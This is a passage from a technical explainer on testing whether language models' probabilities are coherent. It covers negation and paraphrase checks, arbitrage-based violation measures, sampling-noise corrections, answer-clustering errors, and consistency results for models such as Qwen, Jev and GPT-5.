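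The divisor was two for Canberra and is three here because the stakes cover more tickets. Adding events to a set can't lower the profit and may raise it, so averages from a study with 14 questions about each stock aren't directly comparable to those from a study with 40.

### A measure that is stricter near 0 and 1

The gap and the guaranteed profit are the same for the pairs (0.50, 0.60) and (0.89, 0.01), since each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.10. But the first pair implies probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 for the same statement, which are both close to even odds. The second implies 0.89 and 0.99, or odds of about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1.

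Paleka and colleagues built a measure that separates these cases. The bettor trades with a market maker who changes the price of each statement as the bettor trades. Moving a price from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the statement is true and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it is false, using natural logarithms. The bettor chooses the new prices that make the worst-case total as large as possible. If the model gives probability a to a statement and b to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

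V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

For probabilities of 0.85 and 0.35, the square roots are √(0.85 × 0.65) ≈ 0.743 and √(0.15 × 0.35) ≈ 0.229. They sum to 0.972, so V is about 0.056. The bettor's new price for Canberra is 0.743 / 0.972, or about 0.76, and the price for the negation is 0.24. These prices are coherent, so the calculation also gives a repaired probability of 0.76 for Canberra. This is the midpoint between 0.85 and 0.65 (1 − 0.35) on the log-odds scale, which stretches out the probabilities near 0 and 1.

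If the capital is Canberra, the bettor loses 0.106 on "Canberra", having pushed its price down, and gains 0.162 on the negation. If it isn't, the bettor gains 0.452 on "Canberra" and loses 0.396 on the negation. The profit is 0.056 either way.

| Probabilities of a statement and its negation | Absolute gap | Guaranteed profit per unit staked | Logarithmic measure | Repaired probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
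| 0.85 and 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.45 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.97 |

On the logarithmic measure, the third pair is slightly worse than the first, although its gap is half as large. Whether this ranking is appropriate depends on how the probabilities are used. The difference between 0.89 and 0.99 matters to someone insuring against rare events, but not to someone who only wants the likelier answer.

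Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a violation if the measure reaches 0.01. That is roughly the score of a forecaster who gives the Republican and Democratic candidates a combined 110 per cent chance of winning an election.

### Ten checks on forecasting models

This work extends Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, which proposed testing models for logical consistency when nobody can yet tell whether their answers are correct. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 one-sentence forecasting questions and found violations of constraints as simple as negation. Each check had its own measure, usually a linear one, which made it hard to add up scores from different checks, so Paleka and colleagues wanted a single unit for all of them.

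The researchers also wanted to know whether coherence predicts accuracy, so they needed questions whose outcomes they knew but the models didn't. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and mid-August 2024. Language models wrote another 2,621 from news articles published that July and August. News mostly reports things that happened, so questions drawn from it tend to resolve "yes". To counter this, GPT-4o wrote variants about other companies or countries, for instance turning a question about Tesla in China into one about Ford in the United States. A model with internet access looked up the outcomes and got fewer than 5 per cent wrong.

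GPT-4o then wrote the linked questions. A relevance score screened out strange combinations, such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice production, and another filter rejected sets whose logic was wrong. The forecasters were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini, o1-preview and three sizes of Llama 3.1, several of them tested both with and without written reasoning. Each model except o1-preview answered 5,000 sets of linked questions, 500 per check. Because of its cost, o1-preview answered only 50 sets per check. Every question was in a separate prompt. The models answered with a number between 0 and 1, so the results concern the stated confidence of models from 2024.

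The table gives o1-mini's violation rates and the correlation between each check and forecasting error, all on the logarithmic measure. Forecasting error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). A positive correlation means less coherent forecasters were less accurate. In each cell, the first number is for questions from the forecasting sites and the second is for questions from the news.

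| Check | Constraint | o1-mini violations | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A entails B | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) stays within its limits | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) stays within its limits | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
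| Both together | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
| Disjunction in parts | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | The same rule for three events | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Total probability | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

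The rates for consequence and conjunction are low partly because these constraints are inequalities, which are easier to satisfy.

The two conditional checks predict accuracy best. Over all ten checks combined, the correlation is 0.62 on the forecasting sites' questions and 0.49 on the news questions. With at most fifteen forecasters, though, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance. Paleka and colleagues also dropped any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50 per cent. Better models may simply be better at everything, so they also correlated forecasting error with the models' error rates on college exam questions, and got 0.55 and 0.38 for the same two sets of questions. The conditional checks have higher correlations on both sets, so they probably measure something more specific than general ability.

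### Does repairing the numbers improve the forecasts?

The logarithmic measure gives a repaired probability, which Paleka and colleagues tried using as the forecast. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates a linked one, asks the underlying model both, and returns the repaired probability for the first. They can then apply the same procedure to ArbitrageForecaster itself.

Repairing forecasts once doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Repairing the first forecast against the second gives about 0.55, but repairing the second against the third gives about 0.65, so the two still disagree. Further rounds should bring them closer together. With all ten checks, however, one round takes 49 model calls per question and four nested rounds take 49⁴ calls, which would cost about $2,500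 per question even with GPT-4o mini. The experiments therefore used only a few checks.

Four rounds of negation repair cut GPT-4o mini's violations of the negation constraint on news questions from 43 to 9 per cent. But its violations of the conditional checks got worse, and so did the average over all ten checks, from 0.030 to 0.046. The forecasts also became less accurate, with the Brier score rising from 0.185 to 0.201. Repairing with paraphrases instead cut paraphrase violations from 27 to 3 per cent and improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.175. Four rounds of total-probability repair lowered the ten-check average to 0.017 and the Brier score to 0.173. Paleka and colleagues conclude that repairs reduce violations of the constraint they target but do not reliably improve other constraints or accuracy.

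This is consistent with the repaired prices' guaranteed profit against the original ones, because the guarantee covers the total over both questions. If the capital is Canberra, the repaired 0.76 is a worse answer to the direct question than the original 0.85, and the improvement is all on the negated question. If models forecast worse when a question contains a negation, which would fit the GPT-4o mini result, then averaging in the negated answer will make the direct answer worse.

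### How much incoherence does sampling create?

The studies so far used stated confidence. For cluster probability, we have to ask each question n times and count the answers. Suppose a model is perfectly coherent and says "yes" with probability p to a statement and 1 − p to its negation. If k of n answers to the first question are "yes", the estimate k/n varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. The estimate for the negation has the same variance. The samples are independent, so the variances add, and the measured sum misses 1 by a random amount with mean zero and variance

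2p(1 − p)/n.

At p = 0.5 the variance is 0.5/n, so the standard deviation is √(0.5/n). The error is approximately normal, so the mean absolute gap is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. This is about 0.56/√n. The last column gives the share of pairs that would reach a gap of 0.10, Paleka and colleagues' threshold for probabilities near 0.5.

| Samples per question | Mean gap for a coherent model at p = 0.5 | Pairs with a gap of 0.10 or more |
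|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.056 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | almost none |

Work on semantic entropy usually draws ten samples per question. With ten samples, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly coherent model nearly the same gap as the Canberra pair, and the model would fail four out of five negation tests. The noise is smaller when the probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. At p = 0.9, the mean gap is about 0.1.

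The other measures have noise floors too. For a negation pair, the guaranteed profit is always half the gap, so its floor is about 0.09 with ten samples. The logarithmic measure is roughly the squared gap divided by 4p(1 − p), so a coherent model scores about 1/(2n) on average unless p is extreme. With ten samples, that is 0.05, five times the violation threshold. Constraints with more parts are noisier. If four exclusive answers each have a probability of 0.25 and each gets its own yes/no question, the variance of their sum is 0.75/n, 50% more than for a negation pair. A study may therefore report more incoherence in larger sets of questions only because of this added sampling noise.

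For the squared gap there is an exact correction. Let a and b be the estimated probabilities and D = a + b − 1 the measured gap. On average, D² equals the true squared gap plus the two sampling variances. We can estimate each variance from the same answers and subtract it:

corrected squared gap = D² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1) − b(1 − b)/(n − 1).

Suppose the Canberra numbers came from 20 samples per question, with 17 and 7 answers of "yes". Then D² is 0.040, the two variances sum to 0.019, and the corrected value is 0.021, equivalent to a gap of about 0.15 instead of 0.20. The corrected value for a single pair can be negative. For example, it is −0.056 if ten samples of each question split evenly. We should keep these negative values when averaging over many pairs, because replacing them with zero would reintroduce the bias. Averaging the unsquared gap D also removes the noise, but then positive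 and negative violations cancel.

For a single pair, it makes more sense to test whether the gap is too large to be noise, as Paleka and colleagues' second measure does. It divides the gap by √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)), with a small constant added under the root to avoid dividing by zero. The result is a violation if it exceeds 2.58/√n, the 99 per cent limit for a coherent forecaster. They set n to 400 as a convention because their models stated a single number, but for cluster probability we can use the actual number of samples per question. The Canberra pair scores 0.34, and the limit is 0.82 with 10 samples and 0.26 with 100. Its gap of 0.20 would count as a violation with about 60 samples per question.

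Measured incoherence also depends on how we combine samples. Andrews and Sarkar show that averaging a model's repeated answers and then computing the guaranteed profit never gives a higher profit than computing it for each set of answers and averaging the results. With a hundred answers per question, we should therefore pool them all into one estimate, because ten estimates from ten answers each would be noisier.

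### Errors in grouping the answers

Extra samples don't help if the software groups them wrongly. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* compared several tools for scoring how similar two answers are, using 1,000 pairs of answers for each test. Entailment classifiers, the kind used in the original semantic-entropy method, gave an average similarity of only 0.29 out of 1 to pairs of correct answers in which one was much wordier, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn each text into a vector and compare the vectors, made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs whose answers contradicted each other on the key fact.

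Such errors can look like incoherence in the model. Suppose 70 of 100 answers to the open question name Canberra, but the classifier puts 30 of those 70 in a separate cluster because they are full sentences. The main Canberra cluster then has a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.70. "Yes" and "no" are much easier to sort, so the probability from the yes/no question stays at 0.85. The measured gap between the two forms of the question grows from 0.15 to 0.45, even though the model hasn't changed.

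The order of the answers can also change the cluster probabilities. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a rule for comparing dates in which a missing month or day matches anything. "2000" then matches both "1 January 2000" and "2 February 2000", which don't match each other. If software compares each new answer with the first member of each cluster and "2000" comes first, all three answers form one cluster with a probability of 1. If "1 January 2000" comes first, "2000" joins it and "2 February 2000" starts a new cluster, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

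Chejarla's own procedure avoids this by comparing every other answer with one fixed answer. A coherence test can do the same, since it starts from a known proposition. A judge can decide whether each answer gives Canberra as the capital, instead of sorting all the answers into clusters.

Judges make errors too, but we can correct for them if we know the error rates. Suppose hand-labelling shows that the judge misses 10 per cent of the Canberra answers and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the others. If the true share of Canberra answers is 0.70, the measured share would be 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.636. Solving this equation for the true share recovers 0.70, but adds some uncertainty because the error rates are estimated from a hand-labelled sample.

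### Answers that never came up

Estimates based on string likelihoods rescale the probabilities of the sampled answers to sum to 1, which hides how much probability belongs to answers that were never sampled. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* with two invented cases, both about whose coronation William Walton wrote "Crown Imperial" for. In the first, the sampled answers have a total probability of 0.8, including 0.5 for George VI. In the second, the total is only 0.4, including 0.25 for George VI. After rescaling, George VI has a probability of 0.625 in both cases.

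The difference matters when we compare these probabilities with the answer to a yes/no question. The unseen answers may include other wordings of "George VI", so the total probability of that answer lies between 0.5 and 0.7 in the first case, and between 0.25 and 0.85 in the second. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40 when asked "Was it George VI?", it violates the constraint in the first case but not necessarily in the second. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues therefore keep the unseen probability as a separate quantity, which requires raw string probabilities without the length correction that many implementations apply.

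Counting avoids this problem. The share of answers that name George VI is an unbiased estimate of his cluster probability, provided we picked him before looking at the sample. If we instead test whichever answer is most common in the sample, the estimate will usually be too high. For example, if a model is equally likely to give either of two names, the more common name in ten samples has an average share of 0.62. Compared with a correct yes/no probability of 0.50, that is a false gap of 0.12. We should therefore use one batch of samples to choose the proposition and a fresh batch to estimate its probability.

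The logarithmic measure is especially unreliable when some answers are rare. An answer with a probability of 0.05 has a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in ten samples, which makes its estimated probability exactly zero. Suppose a coherent model says "yes" with probability 0.95 to a statement and 0.05 to its negation, but the samples give estimates of 1.0 and 0.1. The measure is then 0.105, ten times the violation threshold. If both estimates were 1.0, the measure would be infinite. Adding half an answer to each count keeps it finite, but the squared gap is safer for small samples.

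### Wording or logic?

Even a real gap between a question and its negation may come from the wording rather than a failure of logic, because a model may change its answer when the words change even if the meaning doesn't. The test therefore needs a baseline: the gap between two differently worded questions that mean the same thing.

Paleka and colleagues scored negation pairs and paraphrase pairs with the same formula, except that for negation they replaced the second wording's probability with one minus the probability of the negation. On the forecasting sites' questions, o1-mini violated the negation constraint in 58 per cent of pairs and the paraphrase constraint in 56 per cent, and its average score was 0.07 on both. Although o1-mini failed most of the negation tests, these results give no sign that negation itself was the difficulty. On the news questions, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.036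 for negation and 0.013 for paraphrases, so something about negation probably did make it less coherent.

The baseline for cluster probability has two levels. Repeating a question with fresh samples measures sampling noise, and paraphrasing it measures that noise plus the effect of wording. Suppose the mean squared gap is 0.005 for repeated questions, 0.015 for paraphrases and 0.040 for negations. If the effects are independent, wording accounts for 0.010 and negation for another 0.025. The paraphrases should change the prompt about as much as the negations do. Otherwise, the effect of a larger change in wording will be mistaken for an effect of logic.

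Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measure sensitivity to wording more generally. They put each question to a model using several equivalent prompts, keep the cases where the answer means the same thing, and compute the standard deviation of the confidence. Their robustness score is one minus the average standard deviation. They applied it to ten ways of estimating confidence, including token probability and stated confidence, in eleven models of the Llama 3 and GPT-4o era. Most scored high, but a high score is compatible with sizeable gaps. If two prompts give confidences of 0.85 and 0.65, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the robustness is 0.90. The study left out methods that rely on repeated sampling, so its results don't show how stable cluster probabilities are under rewording. The same calculation would work for cluster probabilities if we tracked the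 share of samples giving one fixed answer, such as Canberra, across the prompts.

Xia and colleagues also found that many of the robust methods gave similar confidence to answers with different meanings. A method can be stable because it ignores the content of the question. A model that said "yes" half the time to everything would pass the paraphrase test, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a constant 50 per cent also satisfies the negation and total-probability checks. Such a model would still fail if asked separately about three mutually exclusive answers.

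## Do a statement and its negation get probabilities that sum to one?

Whether the two probabilities sum to one depends heavily on the model and on how its probabilities are obtained. In tests published in 2026, the sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, but by only 0.00004 for GPT-5's stated confidence. The two tests differed in several other ways, so the choice of model may explain only part of the difference. Neither test measured cluster probability, although token probabilities are good evidence about it when the answer is a plain "yes" or "no".

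### Early tests of negation

The first tests used masked language models, which are older models that fill in a missing word. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave these models pairs like "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" and found that they hardly distinguished the two. A model that completes both with "fly" has ignored the "not", but it hasn't necessarily violated the probability axioms, which require the two probabilities to sum to 1 only if they are the probabilities that one particular statement is true and that it is false. Birds can do many things and cannot do many others, so "fly" can have a probability of 0.3 after "can" without having 0.7 after "cannot".

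Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations without showing it any correct answers, partly by requiring its probabilities for a statement and its negation to sum to about 1. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked models' own probability judgments against identities like this one. The judgments were often incoherent, with systematic errors that resembled people's.

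### Ten questions about each text

Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test in September 2026, using 160 short texts that each fit exactly one of three labels. For 100 of them, the task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the premise is that routine screening for substance abuse will require emergency clinicians to feel responsible for the problem, and the hypothesis is that routine screening does nothing for prevention. Of 100 people, 60 called this a contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. The other 60 come from medical papers, and the task is to decide whether the evidence supports answering the research question "yes", "no" or "maybe".

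Each text has three possible labels and ten questions. For each label, one question asks whether it applies, one asks whether it does not apply, and one asks whether the correct label is one of the other two. The tenth question asks which label applies. Each text therefore gives three pairs of a statement and its negation, for a total of 480 pairs.

Li and colleagues put the questions to two systems, one question per request. They collected both token probabilities and stated confidence from Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning switched off. The other system was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. TypeSafe says it trained Jev by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. Jev gives no written answers to sample and cluster, but its results give an idea of how coherent a model can be when probabilities are its main output.

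| | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the sum and 1 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1 | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.10 | 0% | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 0 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 0 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average for "the label is X" | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
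| Average for "the label is not X" | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Average for "the label is Y or Z" | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

The coherent values in the last three rows don't depend on which labels are correct. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each text, so the three labels' probabilities must average one third, and the probabilities of their negations must average two thirds.

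Qwen's token probabilities for "yes" are too low on every form of the question. In 196 pairs, or 41 per cent, "yes" gets less than 0.5 for both the statement and its negation, so a program that accepts any statement above 0.5 would reject both. The same model's stated confidence is too high, and would more often lead the program to accept both. The incoherence therefore depends partly on how we get the probability from the model, and we can't treat either set of numbers as simply what the model believes.

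The stated numbers are also very coarse, with 70 per cent of them either 0.05 or 0.95. Two such numbers either sum to exactly 1 or miss it by 0.9. This helps explain why stated confidence has fewer gaps above 0.10 than Jev but a larger average gap.

### Is the word "not" to blame?

Qwen seems less likely than it should be to confirm that a label is something other than X, however the question is worded. Trouble with the word "not" doesn't seem to explain the 196 rejections, because the question "Is it true that the label is either Y or Z?" means the same thing as "not X" and its token probability was even lower. The entailment label was the worst case. On average, "the label is entailment" got 0.11, so "the label is not entailment" should have got 0.89, but it got only 0.42.

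Double negatives don't explain the gap either. When Li and colleagues left out the two labels that express falsity, Qwen's average gap rose to 0.385, because those labels were among its most coherent.

On 253 pairs selected because the two systems gave similar probabilities to the original statement, the average gap was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. This comparison checks whether Jev only looked better because it was more confident, since probabilities near 0 and 1 leave less room for a gap. Measurement noise is too small to matter much. A coherent system that varied between repeated requests as much as Jev would show a gap of about 0.013, and one that varied as much as Qwen's token probabilities would show about 0.006.

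The size of the gap depends on confidence for Jev but hardly at all for Qwen. Jev's gap averages 0.142 when its probability for the original statement is near 0.5 and 0.018 when that probability is near 0 or 1. Qwen's gap is about as large on confident answers (0.272) as on uncertain ones (0.296). In many pairs, Qwen assigns a very low token probability to "the label is X" but also a fairly low one to "the label is not X". Keeping only Qwen's confident answers therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

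The study's main weakness is that it uses only one wording for each plain and negated question. Wording alone can have large effects. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the accuracy of Gemma 4 31B ranged from 50 to 100 per cent across five ways of asking for the same inference. Li and colleagues' data allow a partial check, because "not X" and "Y or Z" are two wordings of one proposition. The probabilities for these two wordings differ by 0.106 on average for Qwen and 0.060 for Jev. Qwen's negation gap is nearly three times its wording gap, so a real failure of logic seems likely. Jev's negation gap is about the same size as its wording gap, so its remaining incoherence may be mostly sensitivity to wording.

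When a prompt contains probabilities, it is harder to negate a proposition without changing anything else. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) tests simulated agents whose prompts include their own earlier estimate and those of their peers. For the opposite proposition, it replaces every estimate p with 1 − p and leaves the evidence unchanged.

### Three labels and multiple choice

Small errors in the probabilities of single statements add up across several statements. Jev's probability for "the label is X" averages 0.380, which is 0.047 too high, so its probabilities for the three labels sum to 1.14 on average. The sum was above 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Qwen's token probabilities summed to 0.71 on average, and the sum was below 1 for 132 texts. Psychologists have found that people's probabilities sum to about 1 for two opposite outcomes but to more than 1 for three or more outcomes.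 Jev fits that pattern, but Qwen's token probabilities don't.

Qwen's average stated confidence implies that the three labels sum to about 0.91 on the premise-and-hypothesis texts and 1.22 on the medical ones. These opposite errors offset each other in the overall average of 0.342, which implies a nearly correct sum of 1.03.

The multiple-choice probabilities always sum to 1, but they still differ from the yes/no probabilities. For a given label, the average difference was 0.091 for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen's token probabilities. After the three yes/no probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1, the difference was 0.096 for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen, so the choice of format changes how probability is spread over the labels, not just their total. A program that takes some probabilities from yes/no questions and others from multiple-choice questions will therefore combine numbers that don't match.

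### GPT-5 and human judges

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found almost no violation of the sum-to-one rule. They repeated an experiment in which 553 Americans judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states. For each participant, they prompted GPT-5 to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state, as though the result were still unknown. GPT-5 answered 78 questions per session, each with a whole number from 0 to 100.

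In this experiment, "Biden wins Ohio" serves as the negation of "Trump wins Ohio". The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.248 for the human judges and 0.00004 for GPT-5. GPT-5's errors totalled about seven percentage points across all 1,659 pairs, three from each session. The probabilities of the four possible combinations of winners in two states must also sum to 1. Here the average error was 0.001 for GPT-5 and 1.25 for the human judges, so the judges' four probabilities must often have totalled more than 2.

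On average, GPT-5 put Trump 82 points ahead of Biden in Missouri and 39 points behind him in Michigan, so it didn't achieve these sums by answering 50 to everything. Knowledge of the real result doesn't seem to be the reason either. The researchers reran the test with 100 of the profiles and an imaginary 2028 election, and found no significant difference in how close the pairs came to summing to 1.

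However, GPT-5 could see its last seven questions and answers, which made this procedure easier than Li and colleagues' in one important respect. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 reached the second question of a pair, it could still see its answer to the first and only had to subtract that answer from one. Imannezhad and colleagues expect the length of this memory to matter little, but they didn't test other lengths. People judged both candidates in the same block of questions and still missed by 0.248, so having earlier answers nearby isn't enough for them.

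GPT-5 also reasoned at its default setting before answering, and the pairs didn't use the word "not". We therefore can't tell how much of its advantage over Qwen3.8-27B comes from being a better model. Testing GPT-5 on Li and colleagues' 480 pairs in separate sessions would help answer this.

There is some evidence that other models also state numbers that are close to complementary. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had 19 models put numbers on words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The models' averages for opposite words didn't sum to exactly 100, but they came closer than people's did.

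### How saying "no" to everything can look coherent

Some measures of incoherence reward a model for never committing itself, as Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, show with 204 logic problems. Each problem has a set of premises and a conclusion. One prompt asks whether the premises entail the conclusion and another asks whether they entail its negation. The **commitment score** is the sum of the two "yes" probabilities:

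c = P("yes" for the conclusion) + P("yes" for its negation).

Consistent premises can't entail both a statement and its negation, so Mohammad and Hasan counted a violation only when the two "yes" probabilities had a sum, c, greater than 1. They measured the size of the violation as max(0, c − 1), using token probabilities from four small models released before 2025. They treated a problem as decided if the "yes" probability for either the statement or its negation was at least 0.60 and at least 0.10 above the other.

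| Model | Average commitment | Average excess over 1 | Average gap in either direction | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.935 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 0.658 | 31% |
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 | 0.226 | 42% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 79% |

The gap in either direction can be calculated from the two columns before it, because |c − 1| = 2 max(0, c − 1) − (c − 1).

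Qwen2.5-3B has by far the smallest excess, though it decided only 7 per cent of the problems. Mohammad and Hasan call this abstention, but the model answered "no" to almost everything. They rescale the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to 1 for each question, so its average "yes" probability of about 0.06 means an average "no" probability of about 0.94. The right answer made little difference, as the model left 94 per cent of problems undecided when the conclusion followed, 92 per cent when its negation followed, and 97 per cent when neither did.

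This behaviour is useless but coherent. Someone who thought that premises never entail a statement or its negation would be badly wrong about logic without breaking any probability axiom. In 62 of the 204 problems the premises entail neither statement, so "no" to both is correct. A perfect model would therefore have an average commitment of 142/204, or about 0.70.

In Li and colleagues' questions, however, a label either applies or doesn't, so answering "no" to both a question and its negation is as incoherent as answering "yes" to both. A measure that counts only the excess over 1 would miss the double "no". Their averages imply an excess of about 0.015 for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, 0.059 for Jev and 0.088 for Qwen's stated confidence, which would move token probability from last place to first. For a true negation, we should use the absolute gap between the sum and 1.

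A sampled answer can also be evasive, such as "I'm not sure". Suppose a model gives this answer in 90 of 100 samples when asked whether Canberra is Australia's capital, and in 90 of 100 when asked the negated question. In each case, eight of the other ten answers imply that Canberra is the capital and two imply that it isn't. The "yes" shares are then 0.08 and 0.02, which sum to 0.10. If a researcher discards the unsure answers, the shares become 0.80 and 0.20, which sum to exactly 1, so the model looks perfectly coherent even though only a tenth of its answers were counted.

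### What follows for cluster probability

Qwen3.8-27B answered Li and colleagues' yes/no questions immediately, so its cluster probabilities should be close to its token probabilities. Answers that begin with neither "yes" nor "no" could move a typical pair's sum by about 0.05 at most, far less than the average gap of 0.293. If we sampled this model at temperature 1, with the same prompts and no reasoning, its cluster probabilities should show it rejecting both statements in roughly the same pairs.

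That is an inference, because no published study appears to have sampled and clustered answers about both a statement and its negation. Sampling is routine. For example, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) estimates how often models answer "yes" by asking the same question many times, discarding every answer other than "yes" or "no", and calculating the share of "yes" among the rest.

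A direct test would take fairly little compute, since sampling 100 answers to each of the 960 plain and negated questions would require 96,000 one-word replies. An average gap near 0.293 would be clearly larger than the sampling noise, which is at most about 0.056, but we would have to subtract that noise to tell whether a model was as coherent as Jev.

The temperature would need to be chosen carefully, because lowering it can widen an existing gap between the sum and 1. For example, if a statement and its negation get probabilities of 0.11 and 0.42, their sum is 0.47 short of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.015 and 0.34, and the gap grows to 0.64.

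Qwen's results don't carry over to models that reason before they answer. GPT-5's results suggest that such models can do much better, but those results concern numbers that the model wrote with its earlier answers in view, not how often it says "yes". Suppose a model always concludes that contradiction has a probability of 40 per cent, neutral 35 and entailment 25, and says "yes" if a statement's probability is above 50 per cent and "no" otherwise. It will always say "no" to the three labels and "yes" to their negations. Each label then has a cluster probability of 0 and its negation has 1, so each pair sums to 1, but the three labels sum to 0. The model would look perfectly coherent in a test that checked only negation.

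## Does a proposition keep its probability when the question is turned around?

A proposition's probability often changes when the question is turned around. Language models sometimes reject an answer they have just given, accept several answers that can't all be true, or produce a fact when asked in one direction but not in the other. But not all of these failures violate probability theory. Most studies count right answers or matching verdicts, and a model can pass or fail such a test whether or not its probabilities are coherent.

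### Does a model accept its own answers?

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for the sum of 7 and 8, then said "7+8=15" was false when asked to check it. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often models of that time contradicted themselves like this in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They call the prompt that asks for an answer the generator and the prompt that asks the model to check it the validator.

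A model that labelled every answer correct would appear fully consistent on such a test, so the researchers asked for a right answer in some cases and a deliberately wrong one in others. They counted the model as consistent if its later judgement matched the request. For trivia questions, they asked for one correct and one misleading answer, then showed the model both in random order and had it choose between them. Guessing scores 50 per cent on either version.

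GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3 per cent of the trivia questions, 75.6 per cent of the sums, and 62.0 per cent of puzzles in which it had to change one number in an equation to reach a new total. Its average over five tasks was 75.8 per cent, against 79.1 for GPT-3.5. A model counts as inconsistent if it rejects its own answer, accepts its own deliberate mistake, or writes a right answer when asked for a wrong one.

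Later studies use different tasks, and their rejection rates vary with the task. In *RefusalBench* (2025), models wrote test items and then checked them. They rejected 9 per cent of their own items on average, and Claude-4-Sonnet rejected 24 per cent, but they were judging the quality of a test item, not the truth of an answer. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025), models wrote two true and two false statements about a film or book and later judged them without the labels, with considerable self-consistency. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), one checking prompt has the model judge whether an answer and its reasoning are both correct, so a "no" may mean that only the reasoning is wrong.

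None of these rates measures incoherence. Suppose a coherent model names Canberra as Australia's capital with probability 0.70, Sydney with 0.25 and Melbourne with 0.05, and says "yes" to each city with the same probability. If we sample one answer and then one verdict on it, the two agree with probability

0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.555.

This model rejects its own answer 44.5 per cent of the time without violating any constraint, whereas a model that answered "yes" for all three cities would never reject one but would be badly incoherent.

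The same reasoning applies to a finding that looks like bias. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. If a model accepts 30 per cent of other models' errors, for example, those ratios imply that it accepts between 50 and 79 per cent of its own. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a model to check its own work, but a coherent model would behave similarly, since it tends to give the answers in which it has the most confidence and should say "yes" to those more often.

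### Comparing the probabilities

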